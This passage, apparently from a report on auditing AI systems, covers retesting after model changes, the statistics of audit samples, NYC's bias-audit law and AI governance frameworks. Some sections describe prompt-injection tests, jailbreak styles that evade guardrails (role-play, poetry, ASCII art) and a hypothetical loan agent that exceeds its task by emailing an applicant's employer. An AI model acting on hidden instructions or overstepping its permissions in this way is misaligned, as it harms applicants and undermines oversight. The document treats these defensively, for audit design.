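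Such a trial would be expensive, and firms that knew about it would probably take more care than usual. Financial auditors and aircraft inspectors have learned a lot from scandals and crashes that revealed what earlier inspections missed. AI auditors could learn some of the same lessons, with less harm, from flaws they plant themselves.

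## Updating the audit when the system changes

An audit finding describes the configuration that the auditor tested. If the vendor replaces the model behind the bank's loan assistant, the finding may not be true of the assistant officers now use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies the same reasoning to prompts, tools and workflows. Whoever changes one of these should document the change and retest the parts it affects, because the earlier evidence may no longer hold.

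### How quickly a finding can go out of date

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) repeated one bias audit over 13 months. The audit asked language models to read a start-up pitch and decide whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name, gender and university varied. In September 2025 the audit covered four models. A year later, the providers had retired two of them, and a third was no longer available through the original access route. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated name.

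Even that model's pattern of bias changed. In 2025 it favoured founders with French names over those with White American names by 0.30 standard deviations, but it showed no such preference in 2026. Its preference for graduates of elite universities shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. As a group, the nine effects that Facchini measured changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), though no single change passed the strictest test. The first round did not log which model answered, so its records are weaker than those of later rounds.

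DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite graduates 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded elite graduates 33 points more often but gave those it funded only about €9,400 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported a large improvement and missed the wider gap in funding rates.

The preference for elite graduates appeared in all 16 runs, so the old audit was still a good guide to what to look for. An auditor can usually keep a criterion when the model changes, but has to measure the result again.

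Providers may give little warning of changes. Facchini found that providers promised zero to six months' notice and failed to give the promised notice in both cases the study could check. New York City, by contrast, lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

### Which evidence survives a change

A change rarely affects every criterion. For the loan assistant, the effects would be roughly these:

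| What changes | Evidence that expires | Evidence that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Accuracy of summaries, effect of names, refusal letters, resistance to hidden instructions | Completeness of the log, if separate software keeps it |
| Prompt | The same tests, since the prompt affects every output | Completeness of the log, accuracy of the payslip scanner |
| Retrieved data, such as a new lending policy | Suggestions and the reasons in refusal letters | Accuracy of the figures copied from payslips |
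| Tools, such as a new payslip scanner | Accuracy of summaries, resistance to hidden text | Tests of how well officers catch planted errors |
| Users, such as new officers or a heavier workload | Tests of how well officers catch planted errors | Tests of the assistant alone |
| Law or framework | Findings on any criterion whose wording changed | The test results, which the auditor can compare with the new wording |

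Some entries need judgement. A new model may make subtler errors than the old one, and officers could then miss more of them even though the officers haven't changed. New kinds of applicants also matter. If the bank starts lending to students, a random sample of last year's applications will contain few of their documents.

The last row includes NIST's revision of the AI RMF. If NIST renumbers a subcategory without changing its meaning, the auditor only has to correct the reference.

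### A procedure for keeping findings current

The bank and its auditor could work through five steps:

1. Record the configuration behind each test result.
2. Decide in advance what will trigger a review.
3. List which criteria each trigger affects.
4. Retest those criteria.
5. Reissue the finding for the new configuration, or withdraw it.

For every response, the bank should log the model name it requested and the name the provider returned. It should also keep the full prompt, the settings, the assistant's permissions, the instructions to officers, and the versions of the lending policy and the scanner. Facchini had saved the prompts from 2025 and could show that the 2026 prompts were identical byte for byte, which ruled out the prompt as the cause of the change. But Facchini had no log of the models and had to identify them from old code and, for three of the four, billing records.

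*Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) proposes a common format for such records. Each prompt, tool, model and agent has its own version number, an approved combination becomes a fixed baseline, and links between items show what a change could affect. Quessadda-Vial, who works at the consultancy PwC, implemented the format and tried it with three toolkits for building AI agents. The trial is evidence that the format can describe systems built with different toolkits, but not that it makes audits more accurate.

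*The triggers.* There are four types:

- a change, such as a new model name in the log
- an incident, such as a complaint about an invented income figure
- a drift measure past its limit, such as three errors in a week's sample of 50 summaries
- a date, such as 90 days since the last test

A fixed date for the next review guards against changes that nobody noticed. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for deciding whether an AI system may stay in use, suggests at most 90 days between authorisations for the highest-priority risks and at most a year for the lowest. These limits are illustrative defaults and are not based on experience.

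*The map.* In Srivastava's framework, each piece of evidence comes with a list of the parts it depends on and how strongly. The size of a change then determines what happens to the evidence:

| How much the evidence depends on the part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| To some extent | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Hardly at all | No effect | No effect | Review |

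In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Suppose the vendor replaces the model, which is a major change. The error rate on summaries depends critically on the model, so the old result is no longer valid. The test of officers depends partly on the model, so it must be repeated. The log hardly depends on the model, so someone only has to confirm that it still works.

Srivastava lets evidence that needs a retest support the system's existing use until a set deadline, but not an expansion of what the system may do. A claim with invalid evidence goes back to "unresolved". The bank can then no longer say that the system passed, though the system has not necessarily failed. The reissued report should give the new configuration and identify any results carried over from the old one.

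Nobody has tested whether this scheme leads to better decisions, as Srivastava acknowledges. It also doesn't cover a long series of patches that together amount to a major change, and Srivastava advises organisations to set their own limit for these. The bank's most serious difficulty is that it can't grade a change it doesn't know about. It could rerun a fixed set of applications every week and treat an unexplained shift in the results as a major change.

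### Three existing rules for modified systems

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must repeat its conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance do not count. A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so a European bank that retrained a vendor's credit tool on its own loan data might have to repeat the conformity assessment.

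The EU AI Act's definition of a substantial modification sets no numerical thresholds, and the European Commission has planned guidelines on applying it. Providers of credit assessment systems normally carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so even a substantial modification does not necessarily require an outside auditor. Auditors should work from the amended Act, which applies from 27 July 2026 according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The postponed requirements for high-risk systems are not yet in force.

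The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Congress gave it this power in 2022, and the FDA issued guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. For example, a company whose tool detects fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and commit to releasing the new version only if it still detects at least 95% of fractures. If the version passes, the company can release it without another submission, but a change outside the plan may need one.

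ISO certification audits mainly follow a schedule. The certification body carries out surveillance audits every year, which need not cover the whole management system. The organisation also has to report significant changes promptly, and the certification body can respond with an audit at short notice.

| | EU AI Act | FDA change plan | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | A substantial modification | A significant change outside the plan | A date |
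| What can change without a new assessment | Anything planned in the first assessment, or too minor to affect compliance or purpose | Changes within the plan that pass its tests | Individual AI systems, if the management system still meets the standard |
| Who checks | Often the provider | The FDA reviews the plan, and the manufacturer runs the tests | The certification body |

The FDA's approach is the best model for the loan assistant because it sets the tests and pass marks before anyone has a new version to defend. The bank and its independent reviewer could agree that a new model may go live once it meets all six criteria. A device manufacturer decides when to release its own update, but the bank may have to accept the vendor's. The bank's contract with the vendor should therefore require notice of changes and a period in which both versions are available for testing.

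### How many cases a retest needs

Suppose that the auditor tries 300 documents with hidden instructions and none of them changes the assistant's suggestion. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it were p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

This is a one-sided bound. Srivastava uses two-sided intervals, which would give 1.2%, so a report should name the method. Either bound applies only to attacks like those in the test.

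After an update, the bank has to start testing again. If it tests 100 documents on each of three monthly versions, it shouldn't add up the results, because that assumes the failure rate stayed the same across versions, which is what the retest is supposed to check. For each version, no failures in 100 trials gives an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate.

Comparing two versions takes many more cases. Suppose that 2% of the assistant's suggestions contradict the bank's lending policy, and the auditor wants to know whether an update has made this worse. A standard formula gives the number of cases needed for each version:

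n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new error rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size.

| Error rate rises from 2% to | Cases needed per version |
|---|---|
| 6% | about 370 |
| 4% | about 1,140 |
| 3% | about 3,800 |
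| 2.2% | about 81,000 |

If a person needs ten minutes to check a suggestion against the policy, checking 1,140 cases takes 190 hours. If the system is updated monthly, checking a single criterion is more than one full-time job. If the auditor checked only 600 cases per version, they would have about a 53% chance of noticing that the error rate had doubled.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If no update changed the error rate and the auditor made 12 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%. A stricter level for each comparison would reduce this to about 5%, but the auditor would then need roughly 2,000 cases per version.

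Slow deterioration is harder still to detect. If the error rate rose by 0.2 percentage points a month, it would double in ten months, but each month's comparison with the previous version would almost certainly miss the increase. So the auditor should also compare every version with the original.

The bank can reduce the work in several ways:

- *Run both versions on the same applications.* Only the cases where one version is right and the other wrong then affect the comparison. If the new version introduces errors in 2.5% of cases and corrects errors in 0.5%, about 590 applications are enough to detect the rise from 2% to 4%.
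- *Automate the scoring where possible.* Facchini could use 5,400 calls per run because software read the answers. The bank's test with changed names could work the same way, since a program can compare two suggestions.
- *Use small samples to catch large changes.* Suppose that someone checks 50 summaries a week and raises an alarm at three errors. With a true error rate of 1%, this produces a false alarm about once in 72 weeks. If the rate jumps to 6%, the alarm comes after about two weeks on average, but if it only doubles to 2%, the average wait is about 13 weeks.

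A sensible schedule would combine the weekly sample with a full retest after major changes. If the vendor releases a major change every month and the bank can't retest each one, the bank should skip some releases. If the vendor doesn't allow that, the bank should give the assistant less to do.

### What NIST's proof shows about fixed safeguards

On 9 June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that, in its view, supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI security. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, NIST scientist Vassilev (2026) adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. The paper applies it to guardrails, the rules and filters that block unacceptable prompts.

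The proof assumes that a system accepts text of any length, that its policy blocks infinitely many prompts, and that a checker accepts a statement only if it is true and has a valid proof. It then goes as follows:

1. Choose a large number n. Only finitely many computer programs have a length of n or less, and each produces at most one prompt. So there are infinitely many blocked prompts that no program this short can produce.
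2. Suppose the checker could confirm this fact for some particular prompt. One could then write a program that searches through all prompts and proofs until it finds such a case, and prints the prompt.
3. That program would itself be shorter than n, because writing down a large number takes few digits. A short program would then have produced a prompt that no short program can produce, which is a contradiction.

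The checker therefore can't confirm some true statements. Vassilev makes a similar argument for real systems, which accept only a limited amount of text, and concludes that some harmful prompts will evade any policy.

That conclusion does not follow from these steps. The unprovable statements are about the length of computer programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful, and they concern prompts that the policy already blocks. The theorem also applies to a filter that rejects every prompt, yet nothing gets past that filter. Such a filter would be useless, but it shows that the theorem alone can't establish that every set of guardrails can be bypassed.

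Vassilev's account of actual attacks supports the conclusion better. People can express the same request in endless ways, such as role-play, poetry or ASCII art. Vassilev also cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

So an auditor has practical reasons not to write that a system is "secure against hidden instructions". The proof does not show that guardrails are pointless or give attackers a method for finding a weakness. It also doesn't establish how often the bank should retest, and it doesn't apply to errors in summaries or unequal treatment. Vassilev claims only that updating the rules with newly discovered attacks "may be effective".

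NIST recommends constant red teaming, regular updates to guardrails, and preparations to limit the damage from attacks and recover quickly. For the bank, this would mean adding new attack documents each month to its existing set of 300. The bank should also make sure that the assistant can't approve a loan by itself, so that even if an attack succeeds, an officer still has to approve the loan.

### CENTRY, a proposal for estimating risk continuously

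Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose replacing occasional risk assessments with an estimate that changes as a system operates. They define risk as expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. If an application to the bank has a 1% chance of a wrongful refusal that costs the applicant $500, and a 0.1% chance of a data leak that costs $20,000, the expected harm is $5 + $20, or $25 per application.

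CENTRY divides this risk among three sources (data, hardware and models) and gives each a budget. It then repeatedly predicts how the system will behave, measures how far the actual behaviour differs, infers which source could explain the difference, and updates its estimates. If the bank's officers normally override 2% of suggestions and the figure rises to 6%, CENTRY would try to determine whether the rise is temporary or reflects a lasting change in, say, the model. It could then switch to another model to bring the risk back within budget.

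Banerjee and Raju support the proposal with one illustrative example and theorems that each depend on stated assumptions. Neither is evidence that CENTRY would detect a fault in a working product sooner than a weekly sample of 50 summaries would.

CENTRY does not observe harm directly, so someone has to specify how bad each outcome is and how much risk is acceptable. An auditor would also want to examine those choices. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone may not reveal which source caused a problem. The basic version does not represent the prompt or the officers separately, though users can add components.

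The budget rule can also miss an excessive risk in one category, because it applies to the total. Suppose the budgets are $5 for data, $5 for hardware and $20 for models, and the estimates are $15, $1 and $10. The total estimate of $26 is within the total budget of $30, although the data risk is three times its limit. An auditor could retest when a system like CENTRY raises an alarm, but should not accept a low estimate in place of a retest.

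### How incidents add criteria

Auditors learn from incidents what their criteria missed. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on handling incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, but may also apply to those that deploy such agents.

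The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They include setting severity criteria in advance, accepting reports from affected outsiders, keeping evidence, and verifying containment before an agent resumes work.

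Suppose the bank turns its assistant into an agent that can email applicants to request missing documents. One applicant has not sent a payslip, so the agent writes to the applicant's employer, which now knows about the loan application. None of the bank's six criteria covers this.

Srivastava sets out six stages for learning from such a failure, and the bank could apply them like this:

1. *Discover.* The applicant complains, and the bank saves the log and the configuration.
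2. *Reproduce.* Staff run similar applications in a test environment and find that the agent contacts employers in 4 of 100 cases.
3. *Contain.* The bank turns off the agent's email access.
4. *Fix.* Engineers add a check, outside the model, that blocks messages to any address except the applicant's own.
5. *Verify.* People who did not build the check try to get around it.
6. *Learn.* The bank changes the audit, which Srivastava requires before anyone can close the case.

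The new criterion might be that the mail system blocks every message to an unapproved address. This is better than a criterion about how often the agent tries to send one, because even if it made no attempts in 300 tests, its true rate could be 1%, or 40 messages a month if there are 4,000 applications a month. The auditor should also check whether the incident casts doubt on earlier findings, such as a privacy review based on the assumption that the agent would write only to applicants.

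If the mail system had blocked the message, the event would have been a near-miss, and the bank could have added the criterion before anyone was harmed. Near-misses are easy to ignore because nobody complains about them, so someone has to read the record of blocked actions.

The bank needs a broader definition of an incident than the agencies use. The agencies treat an action caused by an attacker's hidden instructions as "instructed", so a manipulated payslip would not count as the main cause of a control incident. An invented income figure might not count either. Both should still trigger a review of the loan assistant.

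Incident counts can mislead unless they are compared with how much the system is used. Pan and colleagues analysed tests of self-driving cars in California, in which companies report each time a car leaves autonomous mode. Waymo reported 224 events and Zoox 58, but Waymo's cars had driven much further, so its rate was 0.083 per 1,000 miles against 0.593 for Zoox. The bank should likewise divide its incidents by the number of applications. A new complaints form can also raise the count without any change in the assistant.

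A bank will also see only its own incidents, although the vendor may know of the same fault at ten other customers. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as areas for further work. Until there are common rules, the bank could require the vendor by contract to report such faults, and could then run its own audit after each report.

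## What happened when audits were required and frameworks adopted

New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers since 5 July 2023 to have certain AI hiring tools audited for bias and to publish the results. Researchers have studied how employers, auditors and the city responded. Organisations adopt the AI RMF voluntarily, and there is much less evidence about what happens when they do.

### What Local Law 144 requires

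The City Council passed the law in 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool falls under the rules if the employer does one of three things:

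- relies on its output alone
- gives its output more weight than any other criterion
- uses its output to overrule a conclusion that people or other evidence had pointed to

So the law can apply to a piece of software at one company but not at another. An employer that interviews the top 20 people on a ranking tool's list needs an audit, while one that uses the same tool's ranking as one of five equal factors does not.

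An employer that uses a covered tool must have had an independent auditor test it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates may ask for a human review instead, but the employer can refuse unless another law requires an alternative, for example because of a disability (Wright et al., *Null Compliance*, 2024). These duties fall on the employer, not the vendor, although the vendor usually holds the data. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

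The auditor compares applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Age and disability are not part of the required audit. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.50, or 0.60. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

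Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.60, far below the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule of thumb, and keep using the tool without breaking the law. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a rejected applicant could use the published figure in a lawsuit.

### How a correct ratio can mislead

An auditor can follow the rules, do the arithmetic correctly and still miss a large difference between groups.

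One problem is that comparing scores at the median can miss a disparity at the cutoff the employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.48/0.52, or 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and they are 14 men and 6 women, the ratio at that cutoff is 0.43. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that auditors measure disparities at every point in the range of scores.

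Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. According to National Law Review, an employer can rely on a pooled audit if it gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool. Pooling can hide disparities at individual employers. Suppose the tool selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women at one employer, and 20 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women at another. Each employer's own data give a ratio of 0.50 for one sex, but the pooled data give a ratio of 1, with 60 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women selected. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) raises the same concern about merging data from different positions, and notes that the city's guidance does not address it.

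Many applicants don't state their sex or race. DCWP (2023) requires the published summary to give the number of people left out for this reason. It also lets the auditor omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Gerchick and colleagues work out how much the missing people could matter. If a tool selected s of n people known to belong to a group, and x applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

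s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose that another 20 applicants in the first example had not given their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them all, its selection rate for women would be 30/120, or 25%, and the ratio would be 0.50. If it selected them all, the rate would be 50/120, or 42%, and the ratio would be 0.83. The true ratio could therefore be above or below 0.80, even though the published ratio is 0.60. These are extreme cases, since the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group.

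### Turning the law into audit criteria

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules leave many decisions to the auditor, including how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes filling this gap with a *criterion audit*, in which an independent outsider checks a system against published criteria drawn from a law or standard and reports whether it meets each one.

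The audit has five steps:

1. *Scoping.* The auditor learns how the tool works and how people use it.
2. *Submission.* The company hands over documents meant to show that it meets the criteria, and the auditor forms a first opinion.
3. *Verification.* The auditor checks that the documents are true, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation.
4. *Publication.* The auditor publishes the result on each criterion and an overall opinion.
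5. *Certification.* The system receives a certificate that states whether it passed.

For Local Law 144, Lam and colleagues wrote 14 criteria. Eight concern the impact ratios, including how the company defined the tool, chose its data and decided what counts as selection. Three require a named party to be accountable for bias and to have done that job before the audit. The last three require the company to have assessed the tool's risks.

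The law requires only the ratios, but Lam and colleagues argue that an auditor can't judge the ratios without the rest. Suppose the ranking tool shows recruiters ten applicants per page, and they rarely look past the first. A risk assessment should reveal this. The auditor would then know to check who appears on the first page instead of who scores above the median.

In this version of the audit, the company runs the tests and the auditor checks them. This costs less for a company with its own audit team and spares auditors from checking their own work, but Lam and colleagues accept that it also makes rubber stamping easier. None of the 14 criteria sets a minimum impact ratio, so a tool could apparently pass with a ratio of 0.60 if the company had calculated, disclosed and assessed it properly. Lam and colleagues all work for BABL AI, which has sold bias audits using the method since 2022.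 They know the practical problems well but have not tested whether the method catches more bias than a simpler audit would.

### How many employers published an audit

For a study by Wright and colleagues, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023 for the audit report and the notice to candidates. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might.

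| Employers | Number | Published an audit report | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not listing jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers published both documents.

The study can't show how many of the 95% of employers for which it found no audit were breaking the law. Such an employer might not use a covered tool, might have decided that its tool is outside the definition, might have hidden the report on an obscure page, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell which explanation applies. When Consumer Reports wrote to the employers on the researchers' behalf, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

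The sample also leans towards professional jobs, because the researchers built it largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates. It is good evidence that job seekers rarely find an audit, but it can't support strong conclusions about other kinds of employers, such as those that hire warehouse staff.

The audits that Wright and colleagues found contained 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.8. But employers may be publishing mainly the good results. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including several auditors whose clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Some interviewees thought that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.8.

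An employer with a bad result has a reason to hide it. The largest fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. Publishing a ratio of 0.60 avoids the fine but gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent over a year collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 44 reports covering 116 audits of particular tools and positions. Two of the six researchers work at the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights advocacy group, but the team published its data and code so others can check the results.

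In their collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This need not contradict Wright and colleagues, who counted nine such ratios in 386. An audit can contain 30 ratios, and if each independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of such audits would include at least one. It therefore matters whether a percentage refers to ratios or to audits.

Many of the reports could not support a conclusion in either direction:

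- In 83% of audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. Where a report gave the number of missing people, 70% of its ratios on average could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. If the missing people resembled the other applicants, the share would fall to 28%.
- About 16% of reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. Some auditors generated the scores with a random number function. Random scores treat every group alike, so the ratios come out close to 1 whatever the tool does.
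- In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1. This should be impossible when the most-selected group is the basis for comparison, and it happened mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as that basis.
- For 62% of audits, the researchers could not identify the job the tool was used for.

Some reports from different employers also contained identical results, probably because the auditor had pooled their data. Counting these as separate audits would overstate how much testing was done.

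Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by a new one in 2024, although the law requires an audit each year for a tool still in use. Some employers may have stopped using their tools. Others overwrote the earlier report by posting the new one at the same web address, which made it harder to see whether anything had improved.

### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

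The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's hotline about hiring tools. The hotline misrouted 75% of the calls, so they never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

The staff then re-examined 32 companies that DCWP had already reviewed. DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller found 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. DCWP had mostly not used its own investigation procedures or consulted the city's technology office.

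The comparison is strong evidence that DCWP's reviews missed things, because both sides looked at the same companies. It doesn't give a rate of law-breaking, because the 17 are potential violations, not 17 companies, and nobody has ruled on them. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so the figures can't be used to judge employers that published none.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The first point is weak because DCWP relied on complaints, and most of the test complaints were misrouted. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It also declined to investigate all of the 17, though it may look at some. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these bias audits and would gain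 from stricter enforcement.

Enforcement may now be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division. It also reports that algorithmic decisions are among the agency's priorities. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

### A simulated test of the AI RMF in lending

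Under Local Law 144, employers can meet a narrow requirement without revealing much. The AI RMF is far broader, and an organisation using it can go wrong by producing policies, dashboards and reports that don't change any decisions.

Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, examined this problem with simulated employees of a lender. They gave a language model, GPT-5.5, the text of the AI RMF and asked it to respond to a problem in one of four roles: a senior executive of the whole company, an executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager, or the owner of the AI system. The system was either a model that scores loan applicants or an assistant that helps staff assess applications, much like the bank's loan assistant. There were three problems:

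- a borderline refusal with a weak justification
- an apparent disparity in lending to a protected group, with no clear cause or person responsible
- staff who had come to rely on the system too much and in ways nobody intended

The model answered each of the 24 combinations five times, and a language model scored the 120 responses against a fixed set of rules.

Every response showed an understanding of the role and turned the AI RMF into suitable tasks. The responses differed in what Simons and Broniatowski call *governance value*, which the scorer judged by whether the tasks would help the organisation see a problem, decide what to do and correct it. All 30 responses from the senior executive had governance value, compared with 18 of 30 from the line executive, 6 of 30 from the middle manager and 3 of 30 from the system owner.

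The type of system mattered too:

| | Scoring model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The AI RMF fully fitted the system | 60 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| The response had governance value | 27 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| The response would plausibly reduce risk | 17 of 60 | 5 of 60 |

A scoring model has thresholds, error rates and recorded overrides, so a manager knows what to measure and what to change. An assistant can do harm by shaping what a loan officer notices or how the officer explains a decision. None of the 20 responses for the assistant that staff relied on too much earned full marks for reducing risk, although 16 fully captured how people were using it.

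A study of simulated managers can't establish how real managers behave, because the simulated ones have no bonus that depends on lending more, no fear of annoying their boss and no backlog of applications. They also had exact information about who in the company could make each decision, which real employees often lack. Simons and Broniatowski state that the study is not meant to predict what people in organisations would do. It also doesn't show how often adoption of the AI RMF fails, or that adoption reduces harm.

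The scoring rules also produced part of the result. To earn full marks for governance value, a response in practice had to connect the work to someone with the power to act. A simulated executive has that power, while a system owner who stays in role has to persuade someone else. The paper's very small p-values show only that the model's answers differed reliably between prompts, and more answers would still come from the same model. No person checked the scores in the published procedure, and Simons and Broniatowski name multiple raters and tests with real teams as next steps.

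An auditor can still draw useful questions from the study. At the bank, the branch operations manager owns the criterion on whether officers catch planted errors. An auditor could ask whether that manager can reduce the officers' workload or suspend the assistant if officers fail it, or can only write to someone who can. The auditor could also ask when someone in that post last changed how the bank used an AI system. If no one ever has, the person named in the "owner" column may have little real authority.

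### Evidence from real adopters

Research by Kolo (2025) on mid-sized companies, which Simons and Broniatowski cite, suggests that more organisations know about the AI RMF than adopt it. But "adopted" may mean only "AI RMF compliant", so even an exact count of adopters would not show whether their customers are better off.

There is no evidence that the compulsory audits affected harm either. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

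One employer told Wright and colleagues that it stopped using automated tools for New York jobs because of the law, though it still uses them elsewhere. Counting published audits would miss this change. Whether it helped applicants depends on whether the recruiters who took over were fairer than the software.

A better study would follow the same employers' hiring in New York and in other cities, before and after July 2023, and compare who got interviews. It would have to include employers that dropped their tools or never published an audit. Researchers would need confidential hiring records, which employers have little reason to share. A regulator could obtain them more easily.

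### Legal incentives in Colorado and Washington

A government can encourage the use of a voluntary framework by offering legal protection to those who follow it. Dhiman reports that Colorado's original AI Act recognised the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an *affirmative defence*, which lets a company escape liability by proving a stated fact, even if the accusation is true. Colorado repealed and replaced the Act in 2026, so a company would need to check the new law before relying on this protection.

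This kind of defence gives a company a strong reason to keep records, but it needs a clear test of who qualifies. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 is easy to show a court. The AI RMF has no pass mark and lets organisations choose among its outcomes, so a judge would have to decide how much of it a company must follow. If a judge accepted a few policies as enough, the law would protect companies that had never tested their systems.

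The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed in September.

Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. A contract signed in December may therefore have to leave the criteria open. This isn't necessarily harmful if the auditor waits for the standards, but a company could agree on a narrow scope first and treat it as settled. The auditors' access will matter at least as much as their start date.

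### Who pays, selects, publishes and accredits

Both New York's law and the accord call for outside auditors. According to JD Supra's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date*, New York bars auditors who have helped use, develop or distribute the tool, who have an employment relationship with an employer that wants to use it, or who have a significant financial interest in it. These rules exclude the most obvious conflicts, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor.

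Companies pay their financial auditors too, but Lam and colleagues note that finance has two centuries of precedent on independence and regulators who enforce it, while AI auditing has very little of either. They warn of *opinion shopping*, in which a company looks for the auditor most likely to approve its product. An audit firm that sets itself strict rules may lose customers to one that does the legal minimum. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

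It is also unclear who is qualified to audit. Groves and colleagues found wide disagreement over what makes an auditor legitimate, and identified four roles that auditors play. Lam and colleagues say most training happens on the job.

Each of these arrangements could change, though every option has a cost:

| Question | Under Local Law 144 | Proposed change | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
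| Who selects the auditor? | The employer | A government body | It may be slow or choose people who don't know the industry |
| Who pays? | The employer | The employer, but the auditor may not sell it other services | Small audit firms may not survive on audits alone |
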